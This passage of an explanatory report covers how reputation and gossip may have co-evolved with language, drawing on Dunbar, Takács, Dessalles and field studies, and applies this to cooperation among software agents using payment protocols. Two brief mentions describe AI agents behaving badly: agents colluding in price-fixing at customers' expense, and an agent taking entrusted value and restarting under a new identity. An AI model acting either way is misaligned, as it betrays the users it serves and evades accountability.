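# Reputation, gossip and the evolution of language, and what they imply for cooperation among artificial agents

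## What reputation, gossip and free-riding mean, and the argument to be tested

Reputation is an evaluation of someone that circulates in a group and that people can pass on without agreeing with it. Much of it spreads through gossip, which is evaluative talk about a person who is absent or does not know what others are saying. Several evolutionary anthropologists and social scientists argue that reputation and human language developed together, because talk about absent people let larger groups work out whom to help, avoid or punish. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have drawn on this account to design artificial societies, in which many separate programs, called agents, interact and must keep cheats out without a central authority.

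A hunter who hides meat is a simple example of the problem that reputation is supposed to solve. *Contact in context* (Duda, Narat and colleagues, 2026) records detailed rules for sharing game in three villages on the edge of the Congo basin forest. A man who shoots a monkey owes the heart to his mother, the kidneys to his father, the chest to his maternal uncle and the neck to his brothers. The rules are looser for small animals, and villagers said that now that game is scarce, hunters often hide small catches to avoid jealousy and demands for a share. As long as nobody finds out, a hunter who does this and still accepts meat from others ends up with more than one who shares.

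Something similar can happen between two programs. x402 is a payment protocol that lets a software agent buy data or computation over the web with a digital token pegged to an ordinary currency. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) points out that none of x402's three payment schemes includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. Under the basic scheme, the buyer also cannot reverse a payment, so a seller can take the money and send nothing. An honest breakdown may look the same to the buyer. *SoK* (2026), a study of payment infrastructure for such agents, reports that paying up front can leave a buyer charged but without the service, and that a retry did not restore it.

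In both cases only one or two parties know what happened. The hunter's neighbours must decide whether to send him part of the next kill, and other agents must decide whether to buy from that seller, but none of them were there. How do they find out what happened? Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, ask the same question about software agents that must assess a counterpart they have never met.

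### Two games and the free-rider

Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, define cooperation as bearing a cost so that others benefit. Biologists can readily explain cooperation among relatives, since a gene that prompts its carrier to help kin often helps copies of itself. Cooperation among unrelated people is harder to explain, and researchers use two small games to show why.

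In the donation game, one player, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and two people each get one turn as donor. If both give, each finishes with 2 (3 received, 1 paid). If neither gives, each finishes with 0. If only one gives, the giver finishes with −1 and the other with 3. Refusing saves a player 1 whatever the other does. So if the two care only about their own payoffs, will never meet again and expect nobody else to hear what they did, both refuse and get 0, when both could have had 2.

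The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Four players, A to D, hold 10 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed token becomes two and returns half a token to each player, so the group gains one token overall while the contributor loses half a token. The conflict exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. The table shows how many tokens each player ends with.

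| What happens | A | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody contributes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A alone contributes nothing | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| A contributes nothing, and B pays 2 tokens to punish A | 19 | 13 | 15 |

In the third row A is a free-rider, someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. The other three cannot punish A alone by withholding their own contributions, because that would hurt one another as much as A. In the donation game, by contrast, a player can refuse to help one particular person.

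Groups respond to free-riding partly with norms, which are rules of conduct that members expect one another to follow and disapprove of breaking. But a norm can also create a new way to free-ride. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) gives the example of a rule against attacking anyone who is eating their own food. Everyone benefits from fewer fights, but a cheat benefits more than the rest because he robs weaker eaters while the people who follow the rule leave him in peace.

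One possible way to make breaking a norm unprofitable is costly punishment, which means paying to reduce the payoff of someone who broke it. The last row of the table assumes that each token a punisher spends takes three from the target. If B spends two, A falls from 25 to 19, which is less than the 20 A would have received by contributing. But B drops to 13, while C and D, who contributed as much as B and punished nobody, keep their 15. If A contributes in the next round, C and D benefit as much as B does. They are second-order free-riders, people who cooperate but leave the cost of punishing free-riders to others. Others could punish them too, but those punishers would face the same temptation to leave the cost to someone else, so an explanation of cooperation that relies on punishment must also explain why anyone punishes.

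Reputation appeals to theorists largely because it seems to penalize free-riders with less loss to whoever imposes the penalty. A donor who turns away a known free-rider keeps the 1 he would have spent, and a warning takes only a few words. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) describes reputation as a weapon for cooperators, who punish transgressors by cooperating in the exchange of information. On this view, the second-order problem is smaller but remains. A donor who refuses a free-rider may look like a free-rider himself to anyone who does not know his reason, and a person who listens to every warning but never gives one is free-riding on other people's effort.

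### Reciprocity and the choice of partners

The simplest way to get people to cooperate in the donation game is to have the same two people play it repeatedly. Under direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them, so anyone who refuses to help loses help later. No third party needs to know what happened. This works for neighbours and regular trading partners, but less well as the chance of meeting again falls.

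Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others. For example, Ann helps Ben, and Carla, who was not involved, learns of it and later helps Ann. Giardini and colleagues (2021) explain that this can support cooperation even in a large population where people meet at random and the same two rarely meet twice. They add that the models usually assume that everyone shares the relevant information and that it is honest. These are large assumptions for a group that relies on word of mouth.

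Partner choice is the freedom to pick, leave or refuse those one interacts with. Where people have it, they may compete to look like good partners, which biologists call competitive altruism. Partner choice also changes the penalty for free-riding. Under indirect reciprocity, neighbours still deal with a hunter who hides meat but send him nothing, whereas under partner choice they hunt with somebody else. If everybody does so, the hunter is ostracised, meaning excluded from the group or from its cooperation. Partner choice also needs information, because a person choosing between two strangers needs some way to tell them apart.

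### Dealing, watching and hearing

Giardini and colleagues (2017) follow the psychologists Chris and Uta Frith in dividing the sources of that information into direct experience, observation, and what the Friths call "cultural information".

Learning from direct experience harms the learner most. The agent that paid and received nothing learned something about the seller but lost its payment, and if every buyer had to learn that way, the seller could cheat each of them once. An onlooker can learn without that loss, but has to be present when the cheating happens, and a free-rider can wait until nobody is watching. Hiding meat is one way to avoid being observed.

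Hearing about someone has neither limit. Suppose one person in a group of a hundred cheats another, and everyone who knows tells one uninformed person a day. After six days 64 people know, counting the victim, and on the seventh the news reaches everyone except perhaps the cheat. One person's loss is then enough to warn the whole group, including people who have never met either party, but a false story would spread just as fast.

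With software, the line between watching an agent and hearing about it is a little less clear. Payments through x402 can settle on a blockchain, a shared ledger. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) note in *Tempting the Agent* that blockchain transaction histories are public. A stranger can therefore inspect a payment long after it was made. But somebody usually has to report whether what the buyer got was worth the money. ERC-8004, the protocol that Xiong and colleagues examine, provides a public registry where clients can post scores for the agents they have used.

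In everyday life, people hear about others through gossip. Giardini and colleagues (2021) use the word for any exchange of information about third parties. This report uses it more narrowly, to mean evaluative communication about someone who is absent or unaware of it. "He caught a porcupine yesterday" is not gossip in this sense because it doesn't evaluate the hunter. Adding "and kept it, as usual" makes it gossip, unless it is said to his face, when it is a reproach. Gossip can be praise, and it can be true. A score in a public registry that the agent's owner can read and answer is not gossip by this definition, although it can still spread a reputation.

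### Image and reputation

An image is one agent's own evaluation of another, formed from experience or observation. A patient whose dentist has just filled a tooth painlessly, for example, has a good image of that dentist. A newcomer to the town who has never been her patient can still truthfully tell a colleague that people speak highly of her. He is then passing on her reputation. He believes that a favourable opinion of her is circulating, but he may have no opinion of his own or may disagree.

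The distinction comes from Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, and Sabater and colleagues built a program around it for agents that have to choose partners. They illustrate it with the remark "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater". The speaker has a good image of the man and passes on his bad reputation, and the two don't contradict each other.

People who are undecided about a warning can still pass it on, because someone who reports what others say claims only that they say it. If people repeated only what they believed, the warning would stop at the first listener who had doubts or no experience to judge by. Sabater and colleagues observe that a reputation can spread even where most of the group thinks it undeserved. Reporting a rumour also commits the speaker to very little, so a liar who wants to ruin a rival does best to present the slander as one.

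Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In the best-known models of indirect reciprocity, each player has an "image score", a running summary of past actions that every other player can see. Despite its name, this score is a public record, not a private opinion. Online marketplaces compute a single score from their users' ratings. Giardini and colleagues (2017) call this a centralised image because the users report to an authority and do not talk to one another.

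### The argument in four claims

Sabater and colleagues begin with the idea that reputation "probably co-evolved with human language", for which they cite the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, and go on to design software. Four claims lead from the one to the other:

1. Cooperation beyond kin and regular partners depends on reputation.
2. Reputation in larger groups depends on language.
3. Reputation and language therefore shaped each other's evolution.
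4. Reputation can therefore keep artificial agents cooperative, so long as they can communicate.

Sabater and colleagues hold that engineers need to understand how reputation works in real societies before they can improve the technology. This is weaker than the fourth claim and easier to defend.

The first two claims concern what reputation does for human groups. "Depends" in (1) could mean that strangers would not cooperate without reputation, or only that reputation is one of several supports for cooperation. A group of strangers who cooperated because of courts or paid guards would be a counterexample to the stricter reading. The case for (2) is that members of a large group see little of one another's conduct, so gossip becomes an important channel for learning about it, according to Giardini and colleagues (2021). It also takes something like language to pick out an absent person and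 describe what he did last week in another place.

Claim (3) is a historical claim that language and reputation shaped each other, and its "therefore" is only partly justified. If (2) is right, language changed what reputation could do, so half of (3) more or less follows. The other half, that the advantages of talking about absent people helped bring language about, does not follow, because people could depend on gossip even if language had evolved for some other purpose.

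Claim (4) is about engineering, and it doesn't specify whom the agents should cooperate with. Giardini and colleagues (2017) distinguish how agents perform among themselves from what their users expect. Programs that kept a price-fixing agreement, for example, would be cooperating with one another at their customers' expense.

It is also possible for either of claims (3) and (4) to be true while the other is false. If language first spread because it helped people to teach toolmaking, and gossip was a later use, then (3) is false. Software agents that exchange honest reports about sellers could still stop buying from the one that delivers nothing. Even if (3) is true, (4) could be false, because software agents may escape their reputations more easily than people do. The hunter who hides meat can't change his identity and will need his neighbours next month. Gatta and colleagues point out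 that a software agent may be able to take the value entrusted to it, abandon its identity and start again under a new one, in which case a bad reputation does it little harm.

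## The argument that reputation and language evolved together

Monkeys and apes spend part of each day grooming one another's fur, which maintains the friendships and alliances that protect them from harassment by the rest of their group. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, argued that human groups had become too large for grooming to hold them together, and that language evolved as a substitute that took less time. Later accounts of gossip and language build on his argument, although reputation plays only a small part in it.

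### Brains, groups and grooming

Dunbar began with the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, which many biologists think primates rely on to handle social relationships. He divided its volume by that of the rest of the brain to get a neocortex ratio, and compared this ratio with average group size in 36 genera of primates. Groups were larger where the ratio was higher, and the best-fitting line was

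log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log *C*

where *N* is the mean group size and *C* the neocortex ratio. The human neocortex fills about 1,007 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres. That makes *C* about 4.1 and *N* about 148, which people usually round to 150 and call Dunbar's number. On his interpretation, an animal can keep track of only so many relationships, and the size of its neocortex sets the limit.

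The human ratio is about 50% larger than that of any other primate, so the prediction extrapolates well beyond the data. The equation also raises *C* to a power above 3, which magnifies errors in the ratio. A ratio 10% higher would give a group 38% larger. Dunbar called the exercise exploratory and gave a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231.

He then looked for human groups of about that size. Counts from hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers fell into three levels: overnight camps averaging 38 people, tribes averaging 1,155, and clans or villages in between. In the nine societies with accurate counts for the middle level, those groups averaged 148 people. Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts*, recalls that 150 seemed low to him when he calculated it and that he went to the library only afterwards. If so, he didn't fit the number to the clans. Still,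 the test was lenient, since he asked whether groups of the predicted size existed at any level. He favours the middle level because its members know one another personally.

Next he worked out what a group of 148 would cost in grooming. Across 22 species of Old World monkeys and apes that live in stable groups, the percentage of the day spent grooming, *G*, rose with group size:

*G* = 0.287*N* − 0.772

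Grooming in a group of 148 people would take an estimated 42% of the day, or about five hours out of twelve. The highest figure Dunbar found for any species was 18.9%, in one group of baboons, and he estimated that primates can spend at most around 20% of their time grooming. An ape that also has to find food would not have enough time to hold a group of 148 together by grooming.

Talking takes up less time than grooming because a person can talk while gathering food and can talk to several people at once, whereas grooming occupies the hands and reaches one partner at a time. Dunbar's predicted human group size of 148 is about 2.8 times the chimpanzee average of 53.5, so he calculated that a speaker should reach 2.8 listeners where a groomer reaches one. Counting the speaker, conversations should therefore hold about 3.8 people. When he and a colleague watched groups in a university refectory,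 conversations levelled off at about 3.4 people, and larger groups split into separate ones.

This is a close match, but the limits of hearing alone might explain it. Dunbar himself cites research in which people could not talk comfortably across more than 1.7 metres, which limits a standing circle to about five people. That would keep conversations small regardless of why language evolved.

### What is left without the number 150

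Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the brain calculation with larger datasets and with methods that take account of the primate family tree. Two closely related monkey species may have similar brains and similar groups because they inherited both from the same ancestor, so they shouldn't count as two independent observations. Bayesian models put the average human group between 69 and 109, while generalised least squares put it between 16 and 42. The model that Lindenfors and colleagues consider the best test gave 69, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292. They conclude that nobody can derive a limit on human group size this way.

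Their objection threatens the grooming argument as well as the number. The table puts several group sizes into Dunbar's grooming equation.

| Group size | Where the figure comes from | Share of the day spent grooming |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Lindenfors and colleagues, highest least-squares estimate | 11% |
| 54 | Average chimpanzee group | 15% |
| 69 | Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred model | 19% |
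| 109 | Lindenfors and colleagues, highest Bayesian estimate | 30% |
| 148 | Dunbar | 42% |

In groups of 69, people could just about have managed by grooming, so they would not have needed language to save time. Dunbar could reply that he does not need the brain data, because people live in clans and villages of 100 to 200. That is a better foundation, but Lindenfors and colleagues cite other counts of human groups and networks that produced very different numbers. The reply also assumes that the grooming equation still holds for groups much larger than those of most species used to fit it.

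Dunbar estimated from the size of fossil skulls that language began about 250,000 years ago, when groups would have become too large to hold together by grooming. But he could not explain why early humans needed such large groups, and a better regression would not answer that question.

### Bonding and policing

Even if Dunbar is right about the shortage of time, it doesn't follow that people needed to talk about anyone. Grooming conveys no information about third parties, and a substitute for it need not either. The sociologist Károly Takács argues in *A Reputation-Centered Theory of Human Cooperation and Social Organization* (2022) that people can bond through small talk, touch and smiles, so bonding does not explain why they take the trouble to discuss someone who is absent.

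One of Dunbar's own examples also suggests that vocal grooming is possible without words. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, gather in loose bands of about 110 and exchange closely timed calls, which contain sounds resembling human vowels and consonants. Individuals with stronger relationships call to each other more. Dunbar suggests that the calls help geladas keep up relationships when they have no more time for grooming.

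Dunbar also considered a second function, that language lets people learn how others behave without having to watch them. He took the amount of everyday talk about relationships and personal experience as a sign that language evolved for this purpose. The inference is weak, since people may now use an ability mainly for something that had no part in its origin. He thought the two functions were hard to test against each other, and saw no reason why language could not serve both.

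The difference matters for reputation because bonding and policing call for different kinds of talk. Two friends can bond over the weather, but to police a free-rider they have to identify him and tell each other what he did. Friendship alone may not keep people in line. Dunbar reports that the Hutterites, a religious community who farm together in North America, split a settlement when it reaches about 150 people, because beyond that size they cannot control members' behaviour by peer pressure alone and they don't want a police force.

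The policing argument developed largely apart from the study of primate brains. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the biologist Richard Alexander based his account of morality on indirect reciprocity, which he thought worked because people constantly watch and judge one another as possible partners.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Mobile Organisms* (1993) models individuals who look for a partner, cooperate for a while and then look for another. Direct reciprocity cannot stop a free-rider who leaves each partner after cheating once. How much the free-rider gains depends on how long finding a new partner takes compared with how long an honest partnership would last.

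The donation game can show why. Suppose two partners each give once a day, so that each gains 2 a day, and finding a new partner takes half a day. A cooperator whose partnerships last ten days earns 20 in ten and a half days, or about 1.9 a day. A free-rider gets 3 on the first day without giving, loses his partner and spends half a day finding another, so he earns 2 a day, slightly more than the cooperator. If people warn one another and half of those he approaches turn him away, his search takes twice as long and his earnings fall to 1.5 a day. Enquist and Leimar found that gossip of this kind can protect cooperation, and so can wariness towards strangers, which requires no language.

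In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund built a mathematical model of indirect reciprocity in which donors help those with a good enough record, and cooperation survives if donors know enough about the people they meet. Their models show what a group could gain from talking about its members, but not how people came to talk, because they assume that information can pass from one individual to another.

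### A feedback loop

Takács tries to connect the evolution of reputation with that of language, starting from a group whose members cannot always see one another. While a group stays together, everyone sees most of what happens and there is little to report. But when some members go hunting and others stay behind, only the hunters know who tracked the animal and who hung back. The others want to know, since it affects whom they should reward and whom they should hunt with next. Members of a larger group also cannot always see what the others do.

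This demand rewards people who can give a good report. They need to be able to identify an absent person and make clear who did what to whom. "Ben robbed Carla" and "Carla robbed Ben" contain the same words, but a listener who confuses them will shun the victim. As reports improve, acts that few people saw begin to affect how everyone treats the person who did them. A good reputation then brings more partners, food and influence, and a bad one becomes harder to escape.

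People therefore try to improve their reputations, some by helping and others by boasting or slandering a rival. Listeners have to work out what a speaker knows and wants, which requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's beliefs and intentions. People who are good at this can live in larger groups with more division of labour, where they see even less of one another's conduct and so need reports even more.

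Takács thinks that reputation mattered most in small groups. Two people who deal only with each other can rely on their own experience. In a small group, people cannot see everything, but they know one another well enough to judge a report. They may know, for example, that an accuser has quarrelled for years with the person he accuses. As a group grows, it tends to split into coalitions that disagree about who is trustworthy. A would-be leader then needs allies more than a good reputation, and formal ranks and institutions partly replace reputation in keeping order.

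On this account, gossip does not require groups of 150. A camp of 38 whose hunters leave each morning already has absent members to discuss, so the argument of Lindenfors and colleagues does little to weaken this account. Its weakness is that Takács gives no date for the loop and no estimate of how strongly one part of it drives the next, whereas Dunbar gave numbers that others could check and dispute. Takács describes the theory as speculation and concedes that current evidence may not be enough to justify it.

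### Did gossip come first?

People need at least a simple language before they can gossip, so gossip cannot explain how the first words came about, though it could explain why language later became more elaborate.

Takács's own account of hunting fits this more modest claim. He suggests that early humans gained a great deal by describing prey before they set out, when there was no animal to point at. In this sequence, the ability to talk about absent things developed first through planning hunts, and people could then use it to gossip about absent hunters.

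Von Heiseler (2020), in *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth*, gives reputation an earlier role. He argues that new traits begin when an organism puts something it already has to a new use. The ancestors of land animals, for instance, were fish that walked on the sea floor before they left the water. He proposes that people made the first sentences using objects that already implied a past action, such as hunting trophies. A man who holds up a pair of horns implies that he killed the animal. If a rival rejects the claim, the hunter counters by miming the kill. The mimed action works as a verb, while the horns and the hunter, both in plain view, take the place of nouns.

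If this account is right, people were arguing over reputations before they had a language to gossip in. The hunter is talking about himself to people who can see him, so he isn't yet gossiping. The account is a clever solution to the problem that a verb needs nouns and nouns need a sentence to go in. But nobody can observe the scene it reconstructs, and other reconstructions would fit the same facts.

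### Why believe cheap words?

Even if early humans could name people and describe what they did, their listeners would still have had to decide whether to believe them. A peacock's train is a fairly reliable signal because a bird in poor condition can't easily grow one, but a false accusation takes no more effort than a true one.

Von Heiseler describes a circular problem in which language and cooperation each seem to require the other first. Many researchers hold that language could not have begun unless people already cooperated by telling the truth, since listeners gain nothing by listening to speakers they can't trust. But game theorists explain cooperation among unrelated people by reputation, which spreads through gossip, and gossip needs language.

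Takács replies in part that people seldom have much reason to lie, especially to friends who can return the favour of a useful report. When they do have a reason, he relies on listeners to guard against lies. Listeners consider the speaker's motives, a habit psychologists call epistemic vigilance. They also ask where a story came from and check it with other people they trust. If it proves false, they think less of the person who told it.

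A simple inequality shows how these defences work together. Let *g* be what a liar gains if people believe him, *l* what he loses if they catch him, and *p* the chance that they do. Lying pays only if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*

If a successful slander gains the liar 3 and exposure loses them 9, lying benefits them on average only when the chance of exposure is below one in four. Vigilance and cross-checking raise that chance (*p*), and concern for one's own reputation raises the loss from exposure (*l*).

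This explains fairly well how honest talk could last once people were used to it, but it explains less well how honest talk began, because exposure does a liar serious harm only where news of the lie travels. Before there was gossip, a liar may have lost only the trust of the person he had deceived. Cross-checking also requires a second witness who can talk. Takács notes that people may speak more honestly in private, where they needn't fear retaliation from the person they criticise, but privacy also keeps that person from correcting a false story.

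The circle is an obstacle only if language and cooperation both had to appear complete. Early speech may have required very little trust. A listener can check "there's honey in that tree" by climbing it. A mother has little reason to mislead her child about which berries are poisonous, and hunters who will share a kill all lose if one of them misreports where the herd went. Regular partners can also keep each other honest by direct reciprocity, without anyone else hearing about it. A little more trust would then have made speech a little more useful, and more useful speech would have supported a little more trust. This account is plausible, but it implies that language began with foraging, family and partnership, and that gossip came later.

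### Speech as a way to win allies

Besides explaining why speakers are honest, the argument has to explain what they gain by speaking, since information about a cheat is valuable and they are giving it away. Dessalles (2000), in *Language and Hominid Politics*, raises this objection against Dunbar and tests whether the expectation of something in return could answer it.

Dessalles simulated a population of 500 individuals with two genes. Carriers of the first gave useful information to their own disadvantage, and carriers of the second gave information back when they received some. Individuals with neither gene could receive information without giving any. In the basic version, few returned information and the speakers died out. He then let speakers remember who had responded and favour them next time. For most settings, the numbers of speakers and responders rose and fell without settling.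 When he added a version of each gene that gave only 80% as much information, the original version did not outcompete it. So nothing in this simulation would have favoured more expressive language.

The result is useful, but the simulation tests direct reciprocity, not indirect reciprocity. Dessalles's speakers learn only from their own dealings, and he attributes the swings to their not being able to recognise an unresponsive listener at first meeting. Gossip would give them that information, although speakers would need some reason to take the trouble to warn one another.

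*Why information can be free* describes a different model, in which most of the population starts as silent listeners and speakers lose time they could have spent finding food. The speakers win anyway, because shared knowledge lets the environment support more individuals. This weakens Dessalles's case against sharing information without getting anything in return when the information is about food. A warning about a free-rider does not add food, so the result may not apply to gossip.

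Dessalles draws a second argument from how people converse. Listeners check what speakers tell them, but if speakers gave information in the hope of a return, the speakers should be the ones looking out for cheats. In one of his recordings, a woman reaches into the cupboard of an unheated house and complains that the clothes are wet, and her companion replies that they are only cold. He tests her claim and finds it wrong, but offers no information of comparable value in return.

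Dessalles concludes that speakers exchange information for status. In his account, early humans compete in coalitions, and each does best by joining one with capable leaders. Someone who regularly notices what is unusual, dangerous or promising, and tells others, shows that he would be worth following. In a second simulation, individuals joined the coalition of the best speaker they had heard, speakers gained status from their followers, and successful coalitions rewarded their members according to status. Speaking and following both spread to almost the whole population. This time the gene for giving full information outcompeted the 80% version.

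The second result depends on a strong assumption, which Dessalles acknowledges. He built the simulation so that coalitions led by better speakers were more successful. If better speakers make poor leaders, followers gain nothing by choosing them, and the explanation fails.

On this account, gossip is a by-product. People tell stories about one another's misdeeds because such stories are often surprising or worrying, just as they would talk about a flood. Dessalles argues against Dunbar that a need for social information does not explain why people expect every remark, on any subject, to be worth hearing. His theory still involves reputation, because listeners form an image of each speaker, and that image becomes a reputation if they tell others who is worth listening to. Reputation and language could then have evolved together even if the reputations that mattered were those of the speakers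 rather than those of the people they talked about.

### Tools, foraging and teaching

Other theories explain language by something other than social life. Gärdenfors (2021), in *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure*, traces the form of sentences to the thinking that tool use requires. He argues that other primates understand causes mainly as actions, whereas humans also reason about forces that operate at a distance or out of sight. A hunter who uses poisoned arrows has to know that the poison is still working after the animal has run off. In his account, this reasoning led people to think in terms of events, in which someone or something exerts a force and something else changes. Sentences express events, which is why languages have nouns for the participants and verbs for what happens.

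This explains how speakers came to have sentences that distinguish the one who acts from the one acted upon. The gossip theory takes such sentences for granted, although a speaker needs one to report that Ben robbed Carla. Toolmakers may have developed the form, and gossips may have found another use for it.

The evidence for the link with tools is mixed. In one experiment that Gärdenfors cites, the experimenters dropped a reward down a forked tube into one of two cups, and a sound revealed which one. Four-year-olds did better when the sound came after the drop, as it would if the reward had caused it. Chimpanzees and three-year-olds only guessed. That separates chimpanzees from four-year-olds, but three-year-olds already speak in sentences, so people evidently don't need this skill to do so. However, Gärdenfors reports that six-month-old babies react differently when one object seems to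 push another. Dunbar objects that the timing of human brain growth does not match the record of stone tools well, and that the great improvement in toolmaking came late enough to be a result of larger brains.

Theories based on joint foraging can explain honesty more easily, since hunters who share the meat all want the plan to work. Von Heiseler doubts that planning was enough, because people can coordinate much of what they do here and now without words, and wolves hunt together without them. His objection is weaker when hunters plan a day ahead for a place they can't see. Theories based on teaching can also explain honesty easily. A parent who explains which plants are safe helps her own child, so she has a reason to tell the truth and the child has a reason to believe her. Unlike the gossip theory, though, neither gives much reason for people to become so good at describing one another's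 motives, promises and excuses.

### What "co-evolved" adds

These theories are compatible up to a point. People could have benefited from using early language to plan hunts, teach children and complain about neighbours. But for language and reputation to have co-evolved, it isn't enough that both were useful. A change in each must have altered the natural selection acting on the other, as when flowers with deeper tubes favour moths with longer tongues, which in turn favour deeper tubes.

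For language and reputation, this means that people who were better at reporting on others, or at judging such reports, left more descendants because of that skill, and that the skill made reputation more important in their descendants' lives, which increased the skill's advantage. The influence ran only one way if language evolved for hunting and people later used it to gossip, or if reputation favoured better speakers but better speech did not change reputation in turn. Dunbar's title refers to co-evolution among neocortex size, group size and language, and in that account reputation is at most one of the things that language made possible.

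The descendants could have inherited the skill through culture rather than genes. Children learn words for cheats and rules about who deserves help, and a community with better words and rules may do better than its neighbours even if its members' brains stay the same. This cultural loop could run much faster than a genetic one and could still be running, but it would not explain the origin of the human capacity for language.

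Fossils cannot settle which of these happened, because skulls show how large a brain was but not what people talked about. Takács instead asks for more fieldwork on human groups in unusual settings and closer study of animals that can identify, remember and call to one another as individuals.

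## Evidence from everyday talk, small-scale societies and other animals

Researchers also look for evidence in living people and animals. Some listen to everyday conversation, while others follow disputes in small communities or ask neighbours to judge one another. These observations can show whether gossip and reputation work today as the argument requires, but not whether people used language the same way when it began. Even people who live mainly by hunting and gathering are imperfect stand-ins for early humans, since many also deal with farmers, shops and governments.

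### What people talk about

In 1997 Dunbar, Anna Marriott and Neil Duncan estimated how much everyday conversation is about social life. Observers listened to 45 conversations in public places and noted the topic every 30 seconds. Social topics, such as relationships and personal experiences, took up about two-thirds of the time. Very few of the exchanges contained criticism of anyone.

Szala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2025), including Dunbar himself, point out several weaknesses in that study in *How much conversation content is actually social*. Students in two university cafeterias held more than three-quarters of the conversations. A single observer at each location had to listen and classify at the same time, and might not have heard everything.

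Szala and colleagues repeated the exercise with recordings of 535 informal Polish conversations, some of them in private places. Some speakers learned only afterwards that they had been recorded. Two people independently classified each of 274,954 lines of text, and about 85% of the content was classified as social.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as social. "I slept badly" counts, because it is about a person. When the same team left out personal experiences in a preliminary study, the share was 50.9%. The two coders also disagreed about whether a line was social in more than a quarter of cases, and the researchers dropped those lines. Counting them all as non-social would lower the share to a little over 60%.

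More importantly for the policing argument, the coders recorded whether people were discussing an absent acquaintance but not whether they were evaluating him, so "Ben has moved to Kraków" and "Ben never pays his debts" fall into the same category. The Polish study therefore shows that people talk a great deal about other people, but not how much of this talk is gossip.

The scarcity of criticism in the 1997 study still needs explaining. If language evolved so that people could warn one another about cheats, we might expect the observers to have heard more warnings.

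Gossip may help police behaviour even if people spend little time criticising others. A warning takes a few seconds and each listener needs it only once, whereas friends can discuss their weekends every week. If fear of gossip keeps most people honest, there will also be few offences to report. People may lower their voices to criticise someone in a cafeteria, so observers may miss it. They can also damage a reputation without overt criticism, since a listener who hears "he had a porcupine yesterday and we got none" can draw the conclusion. Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan themselves thought policing might still matter.

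These replies are fair, but accepting them weakens Dunbar's argument, which treated the large amount of talk about relationships as a sign of what language evolved for. If the time people spend on a subject reveals the function of language, then the small amount of criticism is evidence against policing. If it doesn't, the two-thirds figure is not much evidence for a social origin either. The second option seems more reasonable, because people rarely shout "fire", yet it is one of the most useful things they can say.

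### Ten days of gossip in the Netherlands

An eavesdropper rarely knows how the speakers are connected to the person they are discussing, or what they do afterwards. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, therefore asked participants directly. In 2018 they texted 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days. Each text linked to a survey asking whether, since the previous survey, the participant had told or heard anything about someone who was absent or unaware of the conversation. The researchers avoided the word "gossip" because people might have been reluctant to admit to it.

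Participants rated the information as negative in 35.9% of the 5,284 reports, positive in 32.6% and neutral in 31.5%, so nearly a third were not gossip in the narrower, evaluative sense. Only 14.8% concerned someone who had broken a norm. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1997 result because it is a share of gossip, not of all conversation. But about 61% of the reports had some bearing on the target's trustworthiness, most of them without involving a broken norm, and similar shares bore on the target's warmth, competence and dominance.

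People tended to choose listeners they valued more than the target. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants valued their relationship with the listener at 71 on average and their relationship with the target at 48. They valued the target about 21 points less when the gossip was about a broken norm than in other gossip. A friend who doesn't much like the target is unlikely to repeat a complaint to him, so this pattern protects the speaker from retaliation. It may also keep a warning from reaching the target's friends, whom he could cheat next.

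Participants in the study by Dores Cruz and colleagues believed most of the gossip they heard. They rated 63% of it as definitely true, and their average belief rating was 6.4 out of 7. Takács's account of honest talk relies on listeners who consider a speaker's motives and check stories with other people. Participants did believe gossip less when the speaker's interests conflicted with their own or with the target's, but each extra point of conflict on a seven-point scale lowered belief by about a tenth of a point at most. Hearing the same story from more people made no detectable difference to belief.

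This weakly supports vigilance and does not support cross-checking, although ratings that start near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Nobody established which stories were true, so the participants could have been gullible or had honest friends.

To test whether gossip changed participants' opinions, the researchers had asked each participant at the start to rate the 15 people they dealt with most often. In 335 cases, a participant later heard gossip about the trustworthiness of one of those people. When the gossip presented the person as more trustworthy, the participant tended to value the relationship more than the earlier rating predicted, and was more willing to help the person and less inclined to avoid them. Participants were also more willing to confront people they valued, perhaps because they thought the relationship was worth repairing.

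These are the reactions that indirect reciprocity and partner choice require, but they are intentions, not actions. An intervening event, such as a quarrel, could have changed both what people were saying about the target and how the participant felt. The 335 cases also involve people the listeners already knew well, whereas gossip should matter most when the listener has no experience of the target.

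### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, followed what the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari did after criticising one another. In 1974, when they still obtained at least 90% of their food by hunting and gathering, she took notes on 152 conversations in Botswana over eight weeks. She took notes on 156 more in Namibia over six weeks in 1996 and 1997, by which time people had settled in permanent villages. Each camp or village had 20 to 40 residents. She sat with groups of more than three people for three or four hours at a time, and tracked the outcome of each dispute over the following days, weeks or months.

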